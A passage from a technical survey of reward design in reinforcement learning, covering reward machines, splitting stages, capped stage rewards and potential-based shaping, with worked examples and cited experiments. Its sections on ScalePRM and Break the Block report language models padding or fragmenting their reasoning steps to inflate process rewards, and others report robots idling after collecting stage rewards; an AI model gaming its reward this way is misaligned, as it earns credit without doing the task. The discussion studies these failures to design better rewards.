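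Every finished run in the table earns 1 under this scheme, but an agent that switches routes may work on the new one for a long time without a reward to guide it. In the fourth row, the axe brings the gem route to 0.8. If the agent then turns to the gold, it gets nothing for more wood, more iron or the factory, because they bring the iron-bridge route only to 0.7. It gets the remaining 0.2 when it takes the gold.

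The scheme also needs more memory, because the program has to record progress on every route and the agent has to see that record. It also overstates progress when a step uses up materials. For example, after the agent turns its wood into a stick at the workbench, the iron-bridge route still gets credit for wood the agent no longer has.

Counting the stages left on the nearest branch avoids the overstatement, but it can leave a stage unrewarded. The agent starts four stages from the gold, and fetching wood brings it to three. Using the workbench then brings it to three stages from the gem, so the shortest remaining distance is still three and the agent gets no reward for using the workbench.

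*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* also tests a score based on the longest remaining path. In this task, that score would start at five and give double the reward for building the iron bridge. This is because an agent with wood and iron could still be three stages from finishing by the gem route, but once it has built the bridge it is one stage from the gold.

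Leaving a stage unrewarded can cause serious problems. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022) placed an agent on a 16-by-16 grid with walls. The agent could finish by visiting regions A, B and D in turn, or by visiting C and then D. The first route had more stages but covered a shorter distance.

| Regions visited | Fewest stages left | Reward for progress |
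|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | |
| A | 2 | none |
| A, B | 1 | yes |
| C | 1 | yes |

Reaching A earned nothing, because C and D were only two stages away from the start anyway. So the reward drew the agent towards C, even though that route was much longer. Both routes earned the same total over a complete run, so the problem was what the agent could learn, not which policy was best. An agent trained this way seldom learned to finish, while one rewarded only for success did well.

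Balakrishnan and colleagues replaced the stage count with an estimate of the distance left to travel through the remaining regions. The estimate ignored the walls, so it favoured neither route, and the agent learned to finish reliably. To use this estimate, a designer has to know where the regions are, which in CraftWorld means knowing the positions of the materials and workshops.

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) also measures progress along the nearest branch, but it weights stages by difficulty. A move between two states of the automaton is rated as more difficult when fewer combinations of events would trigger it. Two possible events give four combinations, so a move that requires one particular event has a difficulty of log₂(4/2) = 1, while a move that either event can trigger has a difficulty of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42. The calculation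 uses only the task description, so a distant iron mine gets the same rating as a nearby one.

When the agent's success rate stays low, Kwon and colleagues increase the distances to the goal during training. They add the same amount to the distance of every state at the level where the agent is stuck or farther from the goal, and leave the distances of closer states unchanged. This makes the next advance more valuable, but two states that started equally far from the goal remain equally far, even if one lies on a much harder branch.

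SPECTRL instead measures depth from the start of the task. An unfinished gem run with four stages complete would rank above an unfinished gold run with three, even though both are one stage from finishing. But SPECTRL always rewards finished runs more than unfinished ones, however many stages the unfinished runs have completed.

### The all-plans reward machine

Varricchione and colleagues avoid stage rewards altogether. They build what they call a maximally permissive reward machine, which includes every route that a planner can find:

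1. The planner searches for all the partial-order plans that reach the goal. For gold or a gem, there are three.
2. The program lists every linearisation. Each gold plan has two. The gem plan has three, because the agent can fetch the iron at any point before it makes the axe.
3. The program creates a machine state for each distinct way in which one of these seven sequences can begin, and adds a state for the goal.
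4. During training, the machine advances when the latest event continues one of the sequences. Otherwise it stays where it is.
5. The agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal and 0 when it does.

The machine never mixes routes. If the agent has fetched wood and iron, picking up grass does not continue any of the seven sequences, so the machine stays in the same state. The same happens if the agent has fetched grass and wood and then picks up iron. This is the same rule as commitment to a branch, except that an agent that switches loses no reward, because under Varricchione and colleagues' definition the machine moves to its goal state whenever the goal becomes true, however the agent got there. But after a switch, the machine's state does not match what the agent is carrying until the goal is true.

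Varricchione and colleagues proved that, from every starting point, the best policy for this machine is at least as good as the best policy for a machine based on any single partial-order or sequential plan. As in Illanes and colleagues' comparison of those two kinds of plan, this is because the agent can still follow any policy that the narrower machine allowed. If one plan is the fastest from every starting point, adding the others does not improve the best policy.

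The theorem compares machines that come from the same description of the task. For the agent to learn the fastest policy that the environment permits, the description must also be adequate for the goal. This means that the description can express the goal and that a fastest policy passes through the events of at least one plan in an order the plan allows. If the designer leaves out grass and the rope bridge is the fastest way to the gold, the description fails the second condition, and the best policy for the machine may be slower than the fastest one in the environment.

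Neither result covers stage rewards, because both assume machines whose rewards depend only on whether the agent reaches the goal. Suppose a designer adds one point per stage to the all-plans machine and keeps the step cost of 0.01. On the map where the gold takes 40 steps and the gem 60, the agent will choose the gem because that route has more stages. With a machine that includes only the gold plans, it would finish in 40 steps, so the more permissive machine leads to a slower run.

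Giving each route the same total reward removes this preference, and the machine prevents the agent from earning extra reward by collecting grass on the way to an iron bridge. But once stage rewards depend on the machine's state, the agent loses part of its reward when it switches routes, as in the commitment column of the table.

### Experiments with all the plans

Varricchione and colleagues tested the machine in the crafting experiments described earlier, where the three tasks were building a bridge, getting gold, and getting gold or a gem. They arranged the ten 41-by-41 maps for each task so that the best plan depended on where the agent started. On the first bridge map, for example, an iron bridge was the better choice for an agent starting in the upper half, while a rope bridge was better for one starting in the lower half.

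After every 10,000 training steps, the researchers tested each agent from five fixed starting positions. On all three tasks, agents with the all-plans machine earned higher rewards than agents with a single plan of either kind.

For one map of the gold-or-gem task, Varricchione and colleagues traced the routes that the trained agents took from the same starting position:

| Plans in the reward machine | Result |
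|---|---|
| all plans | gem in 60 steps |
| gem only | gem in 60 steps |
| gold by rope bridge only | gold in 63 steps |
| gold by iron bridge only | not finished |

The agent with only the gem plan did as well as the agent with all the plans. A designer who guessed the right plan would therefore have lost nothing here, but a wrong guess either added three steps or left the task unfinished. The iron-bridge agent still failed after 10 million steps, which suggests that it had difficulty learning as well as a longer route, but the researchers do not explain the failure. Counting stages would also have favoured the gem plan on this map, but only because the route with the most stages happened to be the fastest.

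The overall comparison pools all the agents trained with a single plan, including those whose plan suited the map badly, so it shows an advantage over a typical plan but not necessarily over the best plan for each map. However, where the best plan depends on the starting position, no single plan is fastest from every position.

### Reducing the cost of including every plan

Varricchione and colleagues report that agents learned more slowly with the all-plans machine, most noticeably when they could choose between gold and a gem. They recommend the machine when the quality of the final policy matters most. The number of plans can grow exponentially in the worst case, but none of the three tasks had more than three partial-order plans.

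Some of the difficulty may come from duplicate states, as in the two-bridge machine. The gold-or-gem machine has 20 states. Merging those in which the agent holds the same things leaves 11 and permits the same sequences. On a map with 1,681 cells, this reduces the number of situations from 31,939 to 16,810 for an agent that learns separately for each combination of cell and unfinished machine state.

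Varricchione and colleagues propose reducing the number of plans with top-*k* planning, which finds a limited number of the best plans. They would use it to sample a varied subset. Without that variety, the agent could lose its fastest route. For example, a planner that ranked sequences by their number of subtasks and kept the best four would keep the four gold sequences and drop all three gem sequences, including the fastest route on the map in the table above. A planner could avoid this by choosing at least one sequence from each partial-order plan, or by ranking sequences by rough travel time instead.

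Two later papers reduce the resources needed for other kinds of reward machine. One, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025), introduced the agenda reward machines described earlier, which merge states with the same remaining subtasks. This works when the agent has to complete every subtask, but with alternative routes there may be no single set of remaining subtasks. An agent that holds wood and iron still needs either the factory and the gold, or the workbench, the axe and the gem, so the label for its state would have to contain both sets.

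*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action* (2025) instead has the agent learn how the environment behaves and use that knowledge in every state of the machine. A step north has the same effect whether the agent is looking for grass or for iron, so the agent does not have to learn it again for each of the 20 states. The method needs fewer samples than R-max, a standard algorithm of the same type, when R-max treats every combination of environment state and machine state separately. It should suit the all-plans machine well, because the agent would not have to relearn how to move in duplicate states. Neither paper tests a machine of this kind, so the size of the saving is unknown.

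## Splitting a stage into smaller stages

Giving every route the same total reward keeps the stage rewards from favoring one route, but only until someone changes the list of stages. Suppose an agent can build an iron bridge in 30 steps or a rope bridge in 40. Each bridge has three stages worth one point each, every step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and there is no discounting. A second designer then finds the rope bridge's "get grass" stage too vague and replaces it with five stages: enter the meadow, reach the grass, cut it, pick it up and leave the meadow.

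| Reward for the grass | Iron bridge | Rope bridge |
|---|---|---|
| one stage, 1 point | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| five stages, 1 point each | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| five stages, 0.2 points each | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The map, the agent's actions and the bridges are the same in all three rows, but in the second row fetching grass earns five times as much as before, so the agent takes the slower route.

Splitting a stage that both routes share does not affect the choice between them. If the designer splits "get wood" into five one-point stages instead, building either bridge earns four more points. But an agent that fetches wood and then gives up now earns 5 points before step penalties, more than it would have earned for building a whole bridge under the original list.

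### Dividing a stage's pay among its parts

To fix this, the designer divides the original stage's reward among the new stages, as the last row of the table shows. The shares can be unequal, as long as they add up to the original reward. If the designer later splits "reach the grass" in two, those two parts share its reward of 0.2.

Some grading schemes already work this way. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate research papers, arranges its criteria in a tree and weights each one relative to its siblings. It splits criteria until an expert can check each one in under 15 minutes. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses the same kind of tree to grade software designs. In one example, a parent criterion has three subcriteria with weights 2, 1 and 3, so a design that meets the first and third gets 5/6 of the parent's score. If the third were split into ten, those ten together would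 still be worth half of the parent's score.

Holding only the overall total constant is a weaker solution. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long command-line tasks, takes a weighted average of subtask scores, with equal weights by default, so the maximum is 1 however many subtasks there are. But if a rope-bridge list used equal weights, splitting the grass stage into five would raise its share of the total from 1/3 to 5/7.

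Dividing a reward among smaller stages changes its discounted value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for grass at step 20 is worth 0.82. Five rewards of 0.2 at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 are worth 0.89, because most of them arrive earlier. The agent can also receive 0.6 for cutting grass that it then leaves in the meadow.

### From no signals to 52

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of splitting on their 16 simulated kitchen tasks. They trained a separate copy of GR00T-N1.5 at each of eight densities, where density is the average number of rewarded completion signals per task. To create these densities, they had a language model split existing milestones into finer ones while keeping the old ones on the list. They dropped their usual requirement that a milestone represent real progress, but each one still had a test that the simulator could run.

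In one task, the robot puts chicken and a vegetable in a bowl and puts the bowl in a fridge. The middle column shows what the reward covered in that task.

| Average signals per task | Rewarded before the end | Success on all 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 40.2% |
| 1 | chicken in bowl | 45.9% |
| 2.4 | both foods in bowl, bowl in fridge | 49.1% |
| 5 | also grasping each food and the bowl | 50.4% |
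| 10 | also reaching, lifting and carrying | 46.6% |
| 14 | also closing the gripper, hovering over the bowl | 44.1% |
| 29 | five or six checks per milestone | 43.6% |
| 52 | ten or eleven checks per milestone | 37.6% |

At the finest level, the robot earned rewards as its gripper came within a series of shrinking distances of the food. It earned further rewards for touching the food, closing its fingers, holding on, lifting, nearing the bowl, being above it, lowering the food, getting the food inside and letting go. With six milestones, this task alone had at least 60 checkpoints.

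A single signal per task accounted for more than half of the gain from 40.2% to the peak. The difference between 2.4 and 5 signals is too small to matter, given the noise in these evaluations. With 52 signals, the robot did much worse than at the peak. Its performance was worse than with no stage rewards and no better than before reinforcement learning.

Success fell more on longer tasks. As the number of signals rose from 5 to 52, success fell by about 18% of its peak value on the shortest tasks and by 27% and 28% on the two groups of longer tasks.

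### Earlier signals and larger totals

Splitting a stage changes both when the agent receives reward and how much it can receive. Yin and colleagues ran a separate control for each change.

To study timing, they kept the 5-signal lists (80 signals across the 16 tasks), the subtasks and their prerequisites the same. They changed only the tests, so that each fired earlier in the same movement. For example, a signal for grasping a straw would fire during the grasp instead of at the end. This moved 78 of the 80 signals forward by an average of 3.1 action chunks, or about 50 time steps. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. Rewarding a robot before it has a firm grip gives it less incentive to learn the rest of the grasp.

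Delaying a reward can hurt learning too. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained simulated agents that had to block lasers for one another on the way to an exit. They rewarded each agent the first time it crossed each laser, either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. The number of rewards was the same in every version, but the agents learned better the sooner the reward followed the crossing. Both results favour a detector that fires when the subtask is complete, though the laser task is otherwise very different from working in a kitchen.

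Yin and colleagues capped the total stage reward a run could earn but kept all 224 signals of the 14-signal lists. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%.

A cap would help because the stage rewards can otherwise add up to more than the reward for finishing. Under their pacing rule, a robot that works at the demonstrators' speed earns 0.3 per signal and 2.0 for finishing the task, so the stages are worth more than finishing once a list has seven or more signals. Two hypothetical policies illustrate how this affects an agent's preferences. The "finisher" completes the task in 40% of runs and gets through half the stages in the rest. The "nearly" policy completes the task in 20% of runs but gets through 80% of the stages in the rest.

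| Signals | Pay for all stages | Finishing reward as share of full pay | Finisher's average | "Nearly" policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 87% | 1.01 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 57% | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| 14 | 4.2 | 32% | 3.74 | 3.93 |
| 52 | 15.6 | 11% | 11.72 | 13.50 |

The averages treat stages as divisible and leave out discounting. The policy that succeeds twice as often earns more than the other with 5 signals, but less with 14. If the 14 signals were worth 1.5 points in total, the averages would return to 1.85 and 1.66.

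The cap recovered 3.6 of the 6.3 points lost between 5 and 14 signals. The remaining 2.7 points are close to the 3.0 lost to early signals, but that control used a different density, so the match may be a coincidence. Yin and colleagues do not report the size of the cap, and they did not test it together with later signals or at 52 signals, where the total is largest. A cap also differs slightly from dividing the reward among stages. If rewards stopped at a total of 1.5, a robot could reach that limit in its first five checkpoints and earn nothing for the other nine, whereas dividing the reward keeps some for every stage.

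These results come from one model on one benchmark, with one training run per setting, so a density of about 5 may not be best for other tasks.

### Large totals without more stages

A task can be split into more stages without increasing the total reward for completing them. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had a language model write milestones for each web-browsing task, such as opening a forum, starting a post, writing it and submitting it. They trained a second model to estimate progress, with a target of *j*/*K* when the agent has completed *j* of *K* milestones. The agent earns 1 for success, plus a weight multiplied by each change in this estimate. Since progress runs from 0 to 1, the extra rewards in a complete run add up to roughly the weight, however many milestones there are.

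| Weight on progress | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

So fixing the total progress reward does not prevent harm if that total is too large. At 0.5, the total was only half the reward for success, yet the agent did worse than with no progress reward. The robots did well with a larger share. At their best density, the stage rewards added up to about three quarters of the reward for finishing.

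More stages can help when the total reward is moderate and each stage is a real result. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Milestones over Outcome*, trained a model on geometry problems and rewarded the fraction of intermediate results it got right, so the maximum was always 1. When they hid some of these results from the reward, average accuracy fell, from 37.0% with all of them to 33.5% with only the final answer, though scores on one reasoning test were highest with 30% hidden. Their densest setting used the steps of a formal proof, so they didn't test smaller fragments comparable to a gripper moving a little closer to the chicken.

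Splitting a reward across many stages can also make each share too small. Yin and colleagues tried different stage rewards with the default list of about 2.4 signals per task, keeping the finishing reward at 2.0. Rewards of about 0.1 per signal gave 40.0% success, no better than no stage reward. Rewards of 0.3 and 0.5 gave 49.1% and 49.0%, and rewards of 1.0 gave 46.5%. Splitting 1.5 points across 52 signals would give each about 0.03, which may be too little to help even though the total is sensible.

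### When the agent does the splitting

Dividing a reward among stages works only if the designer, not the agent, decides what counts as a stage. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems in marked steps while another model judged them. One reward gave 60% of its weight to the judge's final verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. The solver began to add unnecessary steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and used 39 later, with separate steps for trivial arithmetic.

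An average does not prevent this, because easy steps dilute mistakes. A solution with two wrong steps out of 19 scores 89%. With 20 trivial steps added, it scores 95%.

Another version gave a reward of 1/*K* for each correct step, where *K* was the number of steps the solver wrote. The solver then put its whole solution into a single step, which could receive the full reward of 1. *Break the Block* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that marks its own blocks of reasoning. Without a limit on the number of markers, the model split single calculations into pieces to raise its reward.

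Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the practice of adding up step rewards, because the possible return then grows with the number of steps. They instead value a solution by its worst remaining step. This suits scores for the quality of reasoning but not stage completion, because the lowest score would stay at 0 until the agent had completed every stage, which would amount to rewarding only success.

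### Choosing how finely to cut

A designer can settle the budget first and the list second:

1. Fix the total pay for all stages. About a third of the finishing reward is a reasonable start, since it is close to the best setting for the web agent and to the default for the robots.
2. List a few lasting changes in the world, such as "chicken in bowl" or "door closed", and divide the total among them.
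3. Split a stage only if the agent almost never completes it and a program can detect the completion of a useful part.
4. Divide that stage's pay among its parts and train again. Keep the split only if the agent finishes the whole task more often.

The third step depends on how much practice the agent gets. Yin and colleagues collected 512 runs per training round, or 32 per task if the tasks had equal shares. The robot would then earn the reward for a stage it completes in 1% of runs about once every three rounds, and splitting that stage could help a lot. If it completes the stage in 20% of runs, it would earn the reward about six times a round, so splitting the stage would help less.

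The last stage should normally come a little before success. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) recommends this for the checkpoints from which a robot restarts practice. In a task that ends when a drawer is 0.39 metres open, the last checkpoint is at 0.38 metres. A rewarded stage with the same test as success would only increase the reward for finishing.

A list of stages is probably too coarse if nearly all failed runs earn the same amount. The clearest sign that a list is too fine is that stage reward keeps rising while task success stays flat or falls. The designer can also look for checkpoints that failed runs reach as often as successful ones, such as a gripper coming within ten centimetres of an object.

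Extra milestones may also exclude valid ways of doing the task. Wang and colleagues compared lists of three to six milestones against the outcomes of runs. Going from three milestones to six raised the success rate among runs that completed every milestone from 73% to 85%, but the share of successful runs that completed every milestone fell from 61% to 56%. Before training on a finer list, a designer can score the same recorded runs with the old list and the new one. If the new list reverses the ranking of two finished runs, the split has changed which behaviour earns more reward, and the designer should check how the reward was divided.

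## Paying for progress without rewarding unfinished work

Dividing a stage's reward among its parts keeps the total fixed, but the agent can still collect most of it and stop before finishing. It may also undo and redo a step to earn the same reward again, or lose reward for using up materials the task requires. Bigger bonuses and better records reduce these problems. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive behind them but has its own difficulties.

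### Stopping before the end

Suppose a task has five stages worth 1 point each, and finishing earns another 2, so a complete run earns 7. One policy takes a risky route that finishes half the time and otherwise earns nothing, so it averages 3.5. Another always completes four stages but never finishes, and it earns 4, so an agent that maximises reward will prefer it.

A larger finishing reward helps only if the risky policy finishes often enough. If it finishes with probability *p* and the finishing reward is *B*, its average is *p*(5 + *B*), which exceeds 4 only when *p* is above 4/(5 + *B*).

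| Finishing reward | Chance of finishing needed to beat four safe stages |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 95 | 4% |

An agent early in training may finish once in a thousand attempts. The finishing reward would then have to be almost 4,000 points, and the stage rewards would be negligible beside it. Capping the total stage reward lowers the threshold too, but it leaves some reward for stopping early.

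Yin and colleagues saw this behaviour in some runs, where a kitchen robot collected stage rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. Their pacing rule discourages delay before the next reward, but a robot that is unlikely to earn another reward loses almost nothing by standing still. They do not report how often this happened.

A robot can even earn reward by idling if the reward depends on the level of progress instead of the change in it. Yin and colleagues avoided this when they tested Robometer, a model that estimates progress from camera images as a number between 0 and 1. Until the robot succeeded, they set the reward for each chunk of actions to about 0.07 × (progress − 1), so a robot idling at a progress of 0.8 lost 0.014 per chunk. If they had used 0.07 × progress, the same robot would have gained 0.056 per chunk, or about 1.7 over 30 idle chunks, close to the 2.0 it could earn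 by finishing. Robots trained with the progress − 1 version succeeded on 94.2% of LIBERO-Long episodes, compared with 96.6% for the gated and paced reward.

### Repeated steps and used-up materials

Giving a reward every time an event detector fires encourages a robot to repeat the event. In the lunch-box example with a discount factor of 0.95, packing the lunch directly returned about 1.37. If every opening and closing of the box earns a point, a robot that keeps shutting and reopening the empty box gets about 6.1. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

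Rewarding each subtask only once stops the agent from repeating it for more reward, but the agent keeps its point even if it later undoes the work. Subtracting the point when the agent undoes the work still leaves a small net gain if future rewards are discounted, because the loss comes after the gain. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a robot that earns 1 for shutting the box and loses 1 for reopening it two steps later gains 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1.

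Rewarding an agent for what it currently has can discourage it from finishing a task that uses up materials. For example, an agent building an iron bridge might be rewarded for changes in how many of three facts are true: it has wood, it has iron, and it has a bridge. The count rises from 0 to 2 as the agent collects the materials, then falls to 1 when it uses them to build the bridge. The agent therefore keeps 2 points if it stops with wood and iron, but only 1 if it builds the bridge. A count of completed stages rises from 0 to 3, because collecting the wood and iron still counts after they are used.

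### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. The extra reward for a move from *s* to *s*′ is γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is the score, or potential, of a state. Over an episode that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, these extra rewards add up to

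[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = γ^TΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

In the discounted sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and has the same discount each time, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state.

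The number of completed stages can serve as the potential. For example, suppose a task has three stages that each take one step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The episode ends when the third stage is completed, so the potential drops from 2 to 0 then.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first stage | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.90 |
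| second stage | 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
| third stage, end | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.62 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

The agent gets encouragement early and gives it all back at the end, so its return consists of the finishing reward alone.

An agent no longer gains by idling. If it waits after two stages, it receives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at each step. If it waits forever, its discounted losses total 1.62, exactly what it had earned. Repeating a stage doesn't help either. An agent that completes the second stage and immediately undoes it receives 0.8 and then −1.1, a discounted total of −0.19, the same as if it had stood still for those two steps. In the five-stage example, without discounting, the risky policy is now worth 1 (half of the finishing reward) and the policy that always stops after four stages is worth 0.

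The order and number of stages on a route make no difference, since the sum contains only the first and last potentials. In the choice between gold and a gem, one point per stage gave the gold run 3.6 and the slower gem run 4.4. With the stage count as a potential and no discounting, they score −0.4 and −0.6, which are their step costs. A designer can split "get grass" into five or fifty stages without changing the comparison between the two kinds of bridge. Even a faulty count, such as one that credits the robot for shutting an empty lunch box, leaves the best policies unchanged.

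The argument also holds partway through a task. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published an earlier form of the result in 1975, and the converse depends on an assumption about how the environment can move between states. A designer who knows more about the environment may therefore find other safe rewards.

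Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, point out that the guarantee holds only if the formula uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. If a designer revises the potential during training, for instance after correcting the list of stages, the program must also store the potential it computed when the agent entered a state and use the same number when the agent leaves.

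### Timeouts

The potential must also be zero when an episode ends because time runs out. Suppose the agent in the three-stage task completes two stages and then waits until the ten-step time limit. If the program leaves the potential at 2, the agent keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 2, or about 0.70.

Resetting the potential on success but not at a timeout can be worse than ordinary stage rewards. In the five-stage example, an agent that finishes loses its stage rewards, while one that stops after four stages keeps all 4 points. The risky policy is then worth 1 point and stopping is worth 4, a wider gap than the original 3.5 to 4.

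An exception can arise when experimenters cut a run short merely to start another, as they often do. Many learning algorithms then add an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected if it had continued. Once the algorithm has learned from shaped rewards, this estimate is already lower by the potential of the last state, so setting that potential to zero would deduct it a second time. The designer should use the actual potential when the algorithm adds this estimate, and zero when it treats the timeout as the end of the task. If the deadline is a real part of the task, the agent also needs to see how much time is left.

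### What the agent sees and how it learns

The state the agent observes must include everything the potential depends on, such as the completed set. Molinghen and Lenaerts therefore added a counter for each laser to the agents' input in their laser task, so that an agent could tell whether a crossing would still earn a reward.

A potential that doesn't change the best policies can still make them hard to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. The agent therefore has to unlearn a bad potential, such as the count of true facts. If the agent must cross its iron bridge to reach gold, so that building the bridge does not end the episode, the factory step earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 with this count.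 With a record of completed stages, it earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. Both potentials preserve the best policy, but the count discourages an untrained agent from using the factory.

Even adding a constant to the potential matters. A designer can count completed stages up from zero, or count the remaining ones as negative numbers that rise to zero:

| Three stages, discount factor 0.9 | Counting up | Counting down |
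|---|---|---|
| Potentials | 0, 1, 2, then 0 at the end | −3, −2, −1, then 0 at the end |
| Extra reward for each stage | 0.9, 0.8, −2 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 |
| Waiting one step at the start | 0 | +0.3 |
| Waiting one step after two stages | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Discounted total for a complete run | 0 | 3 |

Counting down rewards the agent for waiting, though it looks more natural because every stage earns something. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024) tested agents in a grid where they had to pick up four flags in sequence and then reach a goal. An agent with negative potentials learned orders of magnitude more slowly than one that lost a point at every step. They explain that the agent started with a value of zero for every action. Since staying in the same stage earned a little more than zero, untried actions looked no better than familiar ones. When they started every value at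 a very large number instead, the agent explored much more.

Counting up has its own drawback, because the −2 at the end outweighs a finishing reward of 1 and leaves the agent with −1 at the moment of success. Finishing is still the right choice, since the rewards for waiting forever would total −2. But an agent early in training that has only compared the immediate rewards, −1 for finishing and −0.2 for waiting one step, may avoid the last stage for a while. Scaling the potential down so that its highest value is well below the finishing reward makes this less likely.

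### Potentials taken from a plan

A designer who has a plan can use the agent's position in it as the potential. Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a maze with six flags spread over several rooms. The episode ended at the exit, where the agent received a reward proportional to the number of flags it carried. The agent could therefore settle for collecting one flag near the exit and leaving.

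Their planner produced a sequence of 16 steps, each a move between rooms or a flag pick-up, and the potential was the number of the current step. If the agent left the plan, it kept the potential of the last planned state it had visited, so it neither gained nor lost by exploring. They compared this with a potential that was a flat count of the flags collected.

Grzes and Kudenko used two learning algorithms and ran each version ten times. SARSA learns only from the steps the agent takes, while DynaQ also builds a model of the maze and practises in that model. Without shaping, SARSA never learned to collect more than one flag. With the flag count alone, it never learned to collect all six flags. With the plan, alone or combined with the flag count, it learned to collect all six in some runs. DynaQ collected 5.4 flags on average without shaping and all six in every run with the plan.

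The flat count imposes no order, but it still biases the agent towards the nearest flag because it rises by the same amount for each one. The nearest flag may not be a good place to start. Grzes and Kudenko compare this to a travelling salesman who always goes to the closest town.

Grzes and Kudenko also tried a potential that allowed many orders. It gave every combination of room and collected flags its value under the best continuation, so the agent could make progress along many routes. With SARSA, this did worse than the less informed potentials. In one run, the agent spread its early attempts over 202 high-level situations, compared with 106 under the single plan. Grzes and Kudenko concluded that the agent did not practise any of the long routes enough before it settled on the short route with one flag. This is evidence for giving a simple learner one order to follow, but it comes from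 a single maze in which leaving early was unusually attractive.

A single plan is risky if it is wrong. Grzes and Kudenko tested four faults:

| Fault in the plan | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| overlooks a door that shortens the route | little harm | little harm |
| relies on a door that does not exist | learning failed | close to the best route |
| leaves out one flag | no better than the plan | better than the plan |
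| collects the flags in a poor order | no better than the plan | better only with the flag count added |

The overlooked door did little harm because using it took the agent from step 6 of the plan to step 9, and the jump in potential rewarded the agent for finding it. The last row matters most for tasks with a flexible order. The guarantee still applied to the plan with the poor order, so the best route remained the best, but in nearly every version the agent did not find a better route than the plan's within the experiment's 100,000 episodes. An unnecessary ordering in a potential can therefore determine what the agent learns in the time available.

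Efthymiadis and colleagues let the agent correct one kind of fault, a plan that includes nonexistent flags. The agent tracks its success rate for each flag. If the rate falls below 0.3, it searches the room where the flag should be. If it finds nothing, it deletes the flag and makes a new plan. With one, two or three imaginary flags, agents that could not revise the plan performed poorly throughout 50,000 episodes. Agents that could revise it took a few hundred episodes to catch up with agents that started with the correct plan.

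This repair would not catch an unnecessary ordering. An agent that follows one still completes every stage, so no success rate falls and nothing triggers a search. Efthymiadis and colleagues left wrong sequences to future work. For now, designers have to look for unnecessary orderings before training, using the tests for causal links and threats.

### Rewarding only the end

A designer can avoid all these complications by rewarding only success. The agent then gets no reward for unfinished work, but it may never learn to finish. Molinghen and Lenaerts studied why learning to finish is so hard. They define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut every route from start to goal. They say a task has zero-incentive dynamics if passing through a bottleneck earns no reward.

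In Molinghen and Lenaerts's main test, four agents had to get past three lasers to reach an exit. An agent could block a laser of its own colour so that the others could pass, but blocking or crossing a laser earned no reward. They trained five algorithms for 4 million steps. Two of these, MASER and HAVEN, were built to discover useful subgoals, but neither did better than VDN, a simpler method without subgoals. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that both can recognise a subgoal only if reaching it earns some reward. When potential-based shaping rewarded the crossings, all five algorithms learned to get every agent to the exit.

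They also showed that the share of rewarded transitions is a poor measure of difficulty. In a small maze, 3 of 101 possible transitions led to the exit and earned a reward. Blocking four unrewarded transitions raised the rewarded share from 2.97% to 3.09%, but an agent moving at random then reached the exit less often. Designers should therefore reward the steps the agent has to get through, soon after it completes them, rather than add rewards just anywhere along the way.

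### Tiered rewards

Zhou and colleagues propose encouraging progress with penalties instead. The designer sorts all states into tiers from worst to best, and at every step the agent receives a penalty that depends only on its current tier, with zero penalty at the goal. One step in any tier must carry a larger penalty than the discounted total for staying in the next better tier forever. The penalty must therefore grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − γ) with each tier further from the goal, where γ is the discount factor.

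If the tiers are the numbers of completed stages, a three-stage task with a discount factor of 0.9 could have these penalties:

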